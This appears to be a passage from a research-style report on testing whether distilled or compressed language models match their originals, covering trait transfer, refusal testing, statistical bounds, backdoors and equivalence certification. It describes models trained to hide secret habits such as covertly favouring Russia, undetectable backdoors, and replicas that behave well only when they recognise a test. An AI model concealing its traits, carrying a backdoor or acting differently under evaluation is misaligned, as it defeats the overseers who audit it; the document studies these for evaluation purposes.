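Simple traits can sometimes pass between model families anyway. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) showed this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They instructed a Qwen model to love owls, wolves or elephants and collected its answers to chat requests and competition maths problems. They removed every answer that mentioned the animal or any of 20 related words, and any that Claude flagged. Then they trained Llama-3.3-70B on the remaining answers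 and asked it to name its favourite animal.

| Training data | Named the teacher's animal | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 answers, used once | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 answers, used 16 times | 2% | About the same |
| Reworded questions, original answers | 22% | 78% |
| Answers reworded in sections | 11% | 73% |
| Answers reworded all at once | 5% | 53% |

The students in the first two rows are about equally good at maths, but only one regularly names the teacher's animal. A buyer who compared only their maths scores would miss this difference.

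Telling the student during training that it loved the animal also reduced the transfer, because the student could then fit the training data with less change to its own preferences. But this worked well only when the instruction named the exact trait, which requires knowing what the teacher might pass on.

Prasanna and colleagues used a favourite animal as a harmless stand-in for worse traits. They warn that the student may have learned only to produce the animal's name more readily, without acquiring a real preference. The experiment shows that a filter can miss something that affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that a teacher's dangerous goals would pass through just as easily.

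### Students that admit what their teachers hide

Prasanna and colleagues also studied more complicated hidden behaviour. Other researchers had made 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a secret habit, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had trained them not to admit it. Prasanna and colleagues used these models as teachers, collecting their responses to everyday chat requests and training the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B to match the teachers' token probabilities.

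They then asked teachers and students 50 questions about themselves, such as what made them different from other AI assistants. They used three sets of instructions, which encouraged honesty to different degrees. These are the average shares of answers that admitted the habit:

| Encouragement to be honest | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 4% | 16% |
| More | 7% | 40% |
| Most | 22% | 65% |

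The comparison favours the students, because each student's result comes from the best of many versions saved during training, while each teacher was tested only once. A control experiment suggests this isn't the main explanation. When the researchers distilled an ordinary Llama model with no secret habit, even the best of 35 saved versions falsely admitted to 12 of the 14 habits no more than 1.5% of the time. For the other two habits, the rate reached 16.5%.

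The students didn't learn about the habits mainly from examples in the training data, since removing every response that showed the habit made no significant difference. One teacher's habit was to become more cheerful as a conversation went on, which could not appear in the data because each conversation had only one reply. With the strongest encouragement, students of that teacher described the habit in over 80% of answers, compared with 22.5% for the teacher.

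A shared base model mattered here too. Under the strongest encouragement, a Llama-3.1-8B student admitted the habits in only 18% of answers, slightly less often than the teachers, though its much smaller size may account for some of the drop. Llama-3.1-70B, which shares its base with the teachers but had different later training, reached 63%. The effect also nearly disappeared when the teachers had learned to hide their habits through another training method. Those teachers admitted the habits 0.3% of the time, and their students did so 7% of the time.

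Prasanna and colleagues suggest that students learn about a habit faster than they learn to conceal it. In some runs, admissions rose early in training and then fell, which fits this idea. A safety evaluator could therefore learn something about a secretive original by questioning a copy. But the exceptions show that a copy's failure to admit a habit doesn't mean the original lacks it. An admission is also evidence only that the copy can describe the habit. The copy may act on it more or less often than the original does.

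### Official tests of open-weight models

Government evaluators now test the safeguards of major open-weight models as well as their abilities. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. But GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did.

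The gap doesn't measure how far the weights differ, because CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards on and GLM-5.2 without any, as users would get them. CAISI also doesn't describe GLM-5.2 as a copy of any other model. The result is a good example of similar scores with different refusals, but it isn't evidence about distillation.

In these tests, CAISI ran a compressed, 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. CAISI checked for serious damage from compression and setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on science and maths benchmarks, but it reports no similar check of refusals. It warns that the same model could give different results through a hosted service, especially in tests of security and safeguards.

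In an official joint evaluation, CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, one of the labs that Anthropic accused. CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. This is what we would expect if Anthropic's claim were true, but it could have other causes. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much K3 learned from Claude, and Moonshot may have put less effort into teaching it to refuse.

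A lab that distils another company's model also decides which behaviours to keep. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. A lab that can add such behaviour can also add refusals, so Anthropic's claim is best read as a prediction about both what labs will bother to do and what distillation does by itself.

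### Behaviours that need their own probes

A tester checking a replica's safety also needs the original model to tell whether the replica is faithful to it. If the replica is a distilled student, the tester also needs the model it started from, to tell whether training removed a safeguard or the student never had it.

Testing whether a replica refuses the same requests as its original takes more than one kind of test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. A replica could match its original on the short requests and still differ completely on the longer tasks.

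Training a model on another model's responses can also weaken its safety behaviour more in some languages than in others. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on o1-mini's responses, the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that were unsafe rose from 2.7% to 4.4% in widely used languages such as Chinese and Italian, and from 8.0% to 14.1% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

Testers should also send each harmful request many times. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks, but a few more attempts got past the refusals. If the original refuses a request 99.9% of the time and the replica 99%, a tester who sends it once to each will almost certainly see two refusals. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 10% for the original and 63% for the replica.

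A replica can pass every refusal test by refusing too much, so testers also need a separate set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, the shop's customers should be able to ask how it stores their card numbers. Testers should also report separate results for personal data, stereotyping, truthfulness and willingness to admit ignorance, since Kini and colleagues found that some of these improved while others got worse.

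Inherited traits are the hardest to test for. Prasanna and colleagues could measure the preference for owls because they had put it there, and they knew which 14 secrets to look for. A company that buys a student of someone else's model doesn't know which traits to look for. It can ask the student open questions about itself and compare the answers with those of the model the student started from, but it will miss any trait that neither these questions nor its ordinary prompts bring out.

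## Can any finite set of tests rule out a rare difference?

A tester who tries 1,000 prompts and finds no difference between a replica and its original can't conclude that the two always behave the same, but can put an upper limit on how often they are likely to differ.

Suppose the refund shop runs both models at temperature zero and counts a difference whenever they make different decisions on a request. If they differ on a share *p* of all requests, the chance that *n* independent random requests show no difference is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible after a clean run, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

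(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, if there are no differences in 1,000 probes, the 95% upper bound on the rate of difference is about 0.3%. A replica that handles ten million requests a day could still decide up to about 30,000 of them differently from the original.

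| Clean probes | Upper bound on the rate | Differing decisions allowed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, so the true number could be zero. But lowering it to one decision a day takes 30 million probes, or three full days of the shop's traffic sent to both models. The rule also applies only when no probe shows a difference, and a single difference among the 1,000 probes raises the bound to about 0.47%.

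### What the rule assumes

The probes have to be a random sample of the requests the replica will receive. Suppose the replica mishandles every request to change the email address on an account, and these make up one request in 1,000. A run of 1,000 random probes has a 37% chance of including none of them. The 0.3% bound would then be correct, because the true rate is 0.1%. If fraudsters later discover the shop and these requests rise to 5% of traffic, the replica will differ from the original 500,000 times a day, though neither model has changed.

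The probes also have to be independent. If the 1,000 probes are 100 requests, each worded ten ways, the bound could be closer to 3%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, as in the table above. It calls the result a first approximation that doesn't cover users who adapt their requests to get around a model's safeguards.

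If the models sample their answers at random, each prompt also needs many answers, as in tests of refusals. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three answers to each safety prompt, as benchmarks usually do, and found no failures in 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model. But a model that fails on a prompt 63% of the time will still give three good answers one time in 20. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a far rarer failure, an unsafe answer with a probability of one in a million, which a tester who samples ten answers per prompt will almost never see.

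Another approach is to extrapolate from test results. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce some unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, and extending the trend gave useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries. These forecasts depend on the trend continuing, so they don't set a bound on the risk. A replica that misbehaves only when it sees one particular phrase may show no such trend.

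### Turnstiles and combination locks

The rule of three never brings the bound down to zero, and a similar limit applies to machines with no randomness. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that no finite experiment can distinguish one finite-state machine from all others. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and next input together determine its output and next state.

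A locked turnstile, for example, stays locked when someone pushes the bar and unlocks when someone inserts a coin. Once it is unlocked, more coins do nothing, and a push lets one person through and locks it again. A second turnstile could work the same way, except that it also opens without a coin if someone pushes the locked bar 1,001 times in a row. No test with 1,000 inputs or fewer can tell the two apart. A test with 1,001 pushes in a row would catch this turnstile, but not one that opens only after more pushes. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, give the general argument that for any finite set of tests, there is a machine that behaves correctly for as many inputs as the longest test contains, and differently afterwards.

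The second turnstile needs about 1,000 extra states to count the pushes. If the tester could somehow know that it had no room for them, a short test would be enough. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, turned this idea into a method:

1. Set a limit on the number of states the machine under test could have.
2. Find input sequences that reach every state of the specification and try every input from there.
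3. Find inputs that tell the states of the specification apart.
4. Follow each sequence from step 2 with each input from step 3. If the machine could have extra states, also insert every possible combination of inputs between the two, up to one input for each extra state.

A machine that respects the limit and passes all these tests will match the specification on every possible input sequence, however long.

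For the turnstile, a push is enough to tell "locked" from "unlocked". If the machine has at most two states, three tests are enough:

| Test | Correct turnstile | Faulty turnstile with three states |
|---|---|---|
| Push, push | Shut, shut | Shut, shut |
| Coin, coin, push | Opens on the push | Opens on the push |
| Coin, push, push | Opens, then shut | Opens, then shut |
| *Extra test:* push, push, push | Shut, shut, shut | Shut, shut, **opens** |

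The first test checks that a push leaves a locked turnstile locked. The second checks that one coin unlocks it and another coin changes nothing. The third checks that it locks again after someone goes through. The faulty turnstile passes all three tests because it has a third state, which it uses to count pushes.

If the tester allows for three states, Chow's method produces six tests, including the one that catches the fault. Each further state doubles the number of tests because there are two possible inputs. Allowing for 12 states requires 3,072 tests, and allowing for 22 requires over three million.

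The number of tests needed grows faster when there are more inputs. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), it grows in proportion to the number of inputs raised to the power of one more than the number of extra states. Moore had already used combination locks to illustrate the difficulty. A box that never opens needs only one state, while one that opens after the right six digits needs six, to remember how many correct digits it has received so far. To rule out those five extra states, a tester has to try all 10⁶ combinations.

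Chow applied the method by hand to three real designs. One, a command language for computer graphics, had seven states and 18 inputs. It needed about 400 tests, averaging four inputs each, which revealed eight errors. But Chow assumed the correct version had no extra states. Allowing for five extra states would have multiplied the number of tests by up to 18⁵, or about 1.9 million. Chow considered it crucial to keep the numbers of states and inputs small.

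### Why this doesn't work for language models

A language model can receive any of tens of thousands of tokens as input at each step, and it has an enormous number of possible states. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model with a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a context window of *K* tokens (the most text it can take into account) is equivalent to a random process with about *T*ᴷ states. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ states.

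Most of those states are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that only some words can sensibly follow any given text, which greatly reduces the number of states. But that number still grows exponentially with the length of the text. With ten sensible choices at each step, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A tester also can't safely ignore the gibberish, because a meaningless string could trigger the difference.

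Since the context window is limited, a tester could in principle skip Chow's method and try every prompt. Peleska (2008) similarly noted that limited hardware makes every computer system finite, but still far too large to test exhaustively in practice. A tester who had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ by now, a negligible share of even the 20-token prompts.

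Newer versions of Chow's method relax some of its assumptions. Vaandrager and Melse note that there is usually no sensible way to limit the number of states in an unknown machine, because one extra yes-or-no variable can double that number. They instead assume that every state is only a few inputs away from a known one, which allows for many more extra states. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to some machines that can move in several ways after the same input. Both guarantees hold only for a limited class of machines, and nobody has a good reason to assume that a replica of a language model belongs to a class small enough to test.

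### Differences that testers can't find

A rare difference can be accidental or deliberately hidden. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. They proved that the company could deliver an altered model and keep a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application so that the model approves it. Without the key, no feasible amount of testing will find even one application on which the altered model and an honest one disagree, even if the bank can query both.

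The rule of three still holds here. The altered model would almost never differ from the unaltered one on ordinary applications, so the bank's bound would be correct, but it wouldn't protect the bank from a customer who had paid the company for help.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) identifies the theorem's cryptographic assumption as the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on them. AI has recently weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security but still takes exponential time, and it doesn't carry over to the related scheme Falcon. The theorem needs only some one-way function to exist, so breaking any one scheme would not invalidate it.

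The result also concerns classifiers and what a dishonest supplier could do. It gives no reason to think that any particular replica has been tampered with.

For some simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor could remain undetectable even to someone who had the weights and the training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* presents stronger constructions that no test can detect, regardless of computing power. It also discusses a 2024 extension of the earlier work to language models with visible weights, which it describes as far from practical.

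There has been some progress on defence. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor can't have cryptographic protection if the attacker installs it only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples teaches the attacker's model to recognise the trigger, it will teach a defender's model to do the same. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this.

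The defender in Kaneko's result has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including examples of the trigger. A buyer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no examples of the trigger. The result is about identifying what triggers a backdoor, not detecting that one exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

Another approach is to remove a backdoor without looking for it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is possible for tasks whose correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a nearly linear relationship. Answering customers' messages is not known to be one of these tasks. The cleaned model also only has to be accurate, so a buyer who wants the original's answers, including its mistakes, might not get them.

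### Random probes and targeted ones

Ordinary differences are easier to find than deliberately hidden ones because they tend to cluster. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, compression mostly changed decisions the original was unsure about. A tester who tried only questions where the original was unsure would have found changes more than four times as often as one who chose questions at random.

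Serious mistakes also cluster. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that many models gave the same dangerous answer on a small set of medical questions. On several of these questions, the serious error rate averaged more than 60% across six ways of running the models, some of which provided reference material. Tests of a medical model's replica should include questions like these.

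Targeted probes can't show how often a replica will differ from the original in ordinary use. If a tester writes 200 awkward requests and the replica differs on 20, that doesn't mean it will differ on 10% of real ones. A clean result is just as hard to interpret, since it covers only the kinds of failure the tester thought of. Nobody writes a probe for a trait they don't suspect, such as one that a student model picked up from its teacher's text even though the text was unrelated to the trait.

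Choosing the categories deliberately and then sampling at random within each gives some of the benefits of both methods. Suppose account-security requests make up one in 1,000 of the shop's requests. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one of them. If the shop instead takes 1,000 at random from its records of such requests and finds no difference, the rule of three limits the rate within that category to 0.3%, or at most 30 differing decisions a day out of 10,000. To combine the results into an overall rate, the shop has to know how common each category is, and the figures become outdated when its customers' requests change. Even an accurate rate is of limited use against an attacker, who will keep sending whichever request works.

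All of this evidence is weaker if the replica can recognise a test. The rule of three assumes that a probe is as likely to reveal a difference as an ordinary request. If the replica copies the original only when it seems to be under test, 1,000 probes that find no difference put no limit on how often it behaves differently with customers. Targeted probes are especially vulnerable because unusual requests are easier to recognise. A dishonest provider could create the same problem by sending suspected tests to the original.

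The shop can avoid much of this by testing answers that the replica has already given. It picks past requests at random, sends them to the original and compares the decisions. The replica's answers can't depend on which requests the shop picks, because it picks them afterward. But by then, customers have already received any bad answers.

### Checking the files

Someone with access to both sets of weights can check some things without sending any prompts. The simplest check is to compare file hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and with modern methods such as SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files with the same hash. If a provider's copy of the weights has the hash that the developer published, the copy is identical to the original for all practical purposes.

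A file match is stronger evidence than any result from prompts, but it covers only the files. Serving software can still change the model's behaviour, and a matching file on a provider's disk doesn't prove that the provider used it to answer a customer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a scheme to address the second problem by checking that a provider ran the model correctly. The scheme is meant to need little enough computation to be practical for large models.

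Hashes can't show whether a compressed or distilled replica behaves like the original. The replica's hash will always differ from the original's, and changing one weight slightly alters the hash as completely as replacing the whole model.

If two providers use the same weights in different software, it may be possible to compare the programs. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) is about checking whether versions of a large model written for different software frameworks perform the same computation. It notes that running both versions and comparing the intermediate numbers gives only empirical evidence. Proofs about programs can apply to very large models because they deal with operations rather than individual weights. But a proof that treats two ways of adding the same numbers as equal ignores rounding, and Thinking Machines got 80 different answers to one prompt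 because of rounding.

### Proving that two networks agree

For replicas with different weights, the ideal would be a proof about the networks' outputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a test checks one input, while a proof covers every input in a stated region. Such a proof would rule out even a deliberately hidden difference, as long as the region included the inputs that trigger it.

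The main technique is to follow the difference between the networks instead of analysing each one separately. Suppose the original multiplies its input by 2, a compressed copy multiplies it by 1.9, and the input can be anything from 0 to 1. Analysing each separately gives an output range of 0 to 2 for the original and 0 to 1.9 for the copy, and those ranges alone would allow the outputs to be as much as 2 apart. But the difference is always 0.1 times the input, so it never exceeds 0.1.

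Real networks have many layers, so the software computes a range for the difference between the two networks at each layer and uses it to compute the range at the next. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates this with two identical copies of a small network. Tracking the difference through the layers gives exactly zero at the output, which proves that the copies are equivalent. Analysing them separately leaves a range of possible differences, because the analysis doesn't preserve the link between the two copies' inputs, which are the same.

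*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) continues a line of research that goes back at least to ReluDiff, a 2020 tool that compared small networks with copies whose weights had been rounded from 32 bits to 16. Some of these networks came from an aircraft collision-avoidance system and had 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights each. A language model with 8 billion weights is about 600,000 times as large. Besides handling that size, a proof for a language model would have to cover a useful range of prompts and every token of the answers.

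A weaker guarantee might be easier to get. *SimCert* (2026) aims to certify that a compressed network probably behaves like its original, without requiring them to agree on every input. The certificate depends on which inputs are likely, so, like the results of random testing, it can become outdated when the network is used differently.

### Comparing what happens inside

The last option is to compare the models' internal activity. The tester gives both models the same prompts, records their activations and checks whether prompts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers compare brains by how much each one's responses differ between stimuli. The paper distinguishes this representational similarity from functional similarity, which concerns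 the models' outputs.

Models can differ in their decisions without differing much in how they represent information, and vice versa. An original and its replica might represent a refund request in nearly the same way but decide differently, if the original scores "Deny" slightly higher and the replica scores "Approve" slightly higher. They might also organise their information quite differently and still reach the same decision every time.

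Internal comparison is therefore most useful for deciding what to test next. If the replica's activations differ from the original's on account-security requests, the shop should test many more of those requests, even if every decision has matched so far. But the comparison also uses a finite set of prompts, and a part of the replica that becomes active only after a rare phrase will look normal until someone tries that phrase.

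## What would a certificate of equivalence have to state?

No finite test can show that a replica never differs from its original. A useful certificate would therefore state how large a difference it allows, in which behaviours and on which prompts, and give evidence that the real difference is smaller. Sellers often claim only that a test found no significant difference, which sounds similar but is much weaker.

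### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose a seller runs 100 of the shop's past requests through both models. The replica gets eight wrong that the original got right, and four right that the original got wrong, so its accuracy is four points lower. If the models were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 39% of the time, so the seller can truthfully report no significant difference.

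If the same replica were tested on 1,000 requests and the proportions held, the split would be 80 to 40. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in 2,000 tests, so the larger test can detect the problem.

A very small test can't find a statistically significant difference. If the original got five requests out of five right and the replica got none, the p-value would still be 6.25%, above the usual 5% threshold. So a seller who wants the test to find no significant difference has a reason to use fewer requests.

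The 100 requests established little. The 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 9.7 points to a gain of 1.7, so the replica could be almost ten points worse than the original.

### Two one-sided tests

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the seller:

1. Before the test, someone declares an equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as equivalent. Say it is 2 points of accuracy.
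2. Both models answer the same questions, and the tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference.
3. The replica passes only if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2 points.

Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests because a replica passes only if they can reject both the claim that it is at least 2 points worse than the original and the claim that it is at least 2 points better. Each test has a 5% error rate. At most one of the claims can be true, so the chance of wrongly passing a replica is at most 5%, even though the procedure uses a 90% interval.

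| 90% interval for the difference, in points | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 to +1.3 | No | Yes |
| −9.7 to +1.7 | No | Not shown |
| −1.8 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| −4.2 to −2.3 | Yes | No |

In the third row, the replica is almost certainly a little worse, but by less than the buyer cares about. A small test now counts against the seller, because it gives a wide interval that won't fit inside the margin.

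*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Amogh Singh, August 2026) applied this test to 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Of the 1,398 comparisons involving copies of older models made by hobbyists and others, 4.9% passed at 2 points and 26.5% showed a significant difference. Of the 309 newer ones from a single vendor, 17.2% passed and 6.1% showed a difference. About 70% of the first group and 78% of the second neither passed nor showed a significant difference, so those evaluations couldn't settle whether the copy was equivalent.

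### How many questions it takes

The required number of questions depends mainly on how often the two models disagree. Each question scores +1 if only the replica is right, −1 if only the original is right, and 0 otherwise. If the models are equally accurate, these scores average zero, and their variance is *d*, the share of questions with a nonzero score. The standard error of the average over *n* questions is then √(*d*/*n*).

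The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the observed difference. To pass, the observed difference must therefore be at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin, *m*. Suppose we want two equally accurate models to pass 80% of the time. The middle 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.282 standard errors of its centre, so the margin has to be 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors wide on each side. This gives

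*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *d* / *m*²

Singh uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, and the choice matters in the paper's main example. It compares two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, made with two popular compression methods called GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 GSM8K maths problems. Averaged over five copies from each method, the scores were 74.28% and 73.70%, a gap of only 0.58 points. But AWQ got 9.12% of the problems wrong that GPTQ got right, and 8.54% right that GPTQ got wrong, a total of 17.66%. For a margin of 2 points, Singh's formula gives

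(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.1766 / 0.02² ≈ 2,730 problems

The value 0.842 leaves 20% of the distribution beyond one limit. It would be correct if the only question were whether one model is worse than the other. In an equivalence test the result can miss on either side, which leaves 20% beyond each limit, so two equally accurate models would pass only 60% of the time. Reaching the intended 80% takes about 3,780 problems. All of the paper's sample sizes for equivalence need the same increase, of about 39%:

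| Benchmark | Typical disagreement | Questions for a 2-point margin, as published | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs far fewer questions, because fewer results differed between the copies and their originals. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed, and a real difference between the models also increases it. If one of the two Qwen versions were truly one point worse, showing that the gap was under 2 points would take about 10,900 problems.

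With 1,000 problems, one pair of these copies could not have passed even with identical scores, because the interval would have run from −2.2 to +2.2 points. GSM8K's test set has only 1,319 problems, so a tester would need to find more problems or accept a margin of about 3.4 points.

### What 17 sellers and researchers reported

Singh also audited 17 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent, or nearly equivalent, to its original. The claims came from papers on compression methods, official model descriptions and vendors' documentation. One was dropped because the sentence recorded for it did not appear in the source.

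None of the other 16 declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number that the developers had measured afterwards. None of the 16 released question-by-question results for the tasks its claim covered, although three did for other tasks. Without those results, nobody outside the company can count the flips or rerun the test.

Five claims lacked enough usable information to judge the size of the test. Some had no sample size or no original to compare with, and one concerned image captions, which aren't simply right or wrong. For the other 11, Singh took disagreement rates from similar published comparisons and used a margin of 2 points. Ten evaluations were large enough, most of them several times over. The original GPTQ paper used 1,838 questions but needed an estimated 2,010, and Singh found that a slightly lower disagreement rate would have reversed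 that result. With the correction for 80% power, the other ten still pass, and the GPTQ paper falls short at every rate Singh tried, though by only about 50 questions at the lowest.

So most of these developers had asked enough questions, but they hadn't said what result would have counted as failure or published the answers. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and we can't tell from 16 claims how common the problem is elsewhere.

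To make such claims checkable, Singh released an open-source package called flipeval, with the sample-size tables and the full results of the paper's own experiments. Singh also proposes that anyone claiming equivalence should:

- declare a margin
- run the paired test at that margin
- report flips beside the change in score
- compare the sample size with the number required
- release the result for every question

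The published tables cover only right-or-wrong scoring. For graded answers, such as a complaint reply scored from 1 to 10, the tester would replace *d* with the variance of the score differences. Singh gives the formula but hasn't tested it.

### A margin for the answers as well

Passing this test shows that two models' average scores are close, but not that their answers to individual questions match. In the most extreme comparison in Singh's collection, a compressed model and its original both scored 42.9% on 198 geography questions, but the copy got 34 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong. If that pattern held over about 7,350 questions, the copy would probably be certified equivalent within 2 points even though a third of its results had changed.

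A certificate therefore needs a separate limit on changed answers. The limit needs only a maximum, because matching the original too closely is not a problem. It should also allow for how often the original changes its own answers. Tolerance-based audits already use this rate to set how much change is acceptable.

### What regulators accept for generic drugs

Drug regulators have long approved copies by equivalence testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended two one-sided tests since 1992, according to its 2001 *Guidance for Industry*. The agency's older *General Guidances* calls ordinary significance testing "not appropriate" for this purpose.

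FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) describes the current procedure. An ANDA is an application to sell a generic drug. In a typical study, healthy volunteers take both the generic and the reference product in random order, with enough time between doses for the first to clear the body. Researchers take 12 to 18 blood samples per dose and calculate the peak concentration and the total exposure over time. For each measure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the reference's must lie between 80.00% and 125.00%. These limits are symmetrical as ratios because 1/0.80 = 1.25.

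These limits don't allow a generic to deliver 20% less of the drug, because the whole interval has to fall within them. A generic with a measured ratio of 95% and an interval of 88% to 103% would pass, but one with a ratio of 90% and an interval of 79% to 102% would fail. The rules are stricter for drugs where small differences could kill or disable patients. Volunteers take each product twice, so that researchers can compare how much the results vary as well as their averages. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that under a 2022 draft these drugs also had to meet the ordinary limits.

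A few blood samples can substitute for measuring a drug's effect because the two products contain the same active ingredient at the same dose. Most drugs taken by mouth have to reach the bloodstream to work, and once there, the ingredient acts the same way whichever tablet it came from. If its concentration over time is nearly the same, its effect should be too. Even so, the FDA often asks for studies both with and without food, and for laboratory tests of some slow-release products in alcohol, which can make them release the drug too quickly.

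How much a tester has to check depends on how the replica was made. If a provider runs the original model's published weights, a matching file hash establishes that the weights are the same. The tester can then concentrate on the serving software, and a modest set of checks may be enough.

For a compressed model, the closest equivalent to a blood level is the set of next-token probabilities, since every answer comes from them. But these probabilities vary with the prompt, and Felicio's altered copies of Gemma showed that you can't tell from the average difference between the copy's probabilities and the original's whether the final answers got better or worse.

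A distilled student is more like a different drug that treats the same illness. No known set of a few measurements would show that its teacher's test results also apply to it, so the student needs its own tests of each behaviour that matters.

### The European rule on "similarly safe or safer models"

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets the evaluation of one AI model partly replace that of another. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A company that signs the code can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, separately for each risk.

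The reference model has to meet three conditions. It must have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or it must have been through the code's full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office must have its report. The company must know enough about the model's design, behaviour and safeguards. There must also be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

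The new model must then meet three more:

- The company doesn't foresee a materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant, up-to-date "light-weight benchmarks" are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may ignore small increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences in design, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that would foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reason to think it is higher.

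Matching the reference model's benchmark scores isn't enough. The company also has to add a safety margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

A web edition of the text, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, makes it easy to trace what the status changes:

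| Duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Internal risk assessment and a report to the AI Office | Stays, and the report must justify the status |
| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Falls away for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Falls away for that risk |
| Updated report every six months for the most capable models | Falls away if the status holds for every identified risk |
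| Public summary of the report, where needed | Falls away |

The comparison is always between single versions of models. A company can't evaluate a version with strong safeguards and apply the result to one without them.

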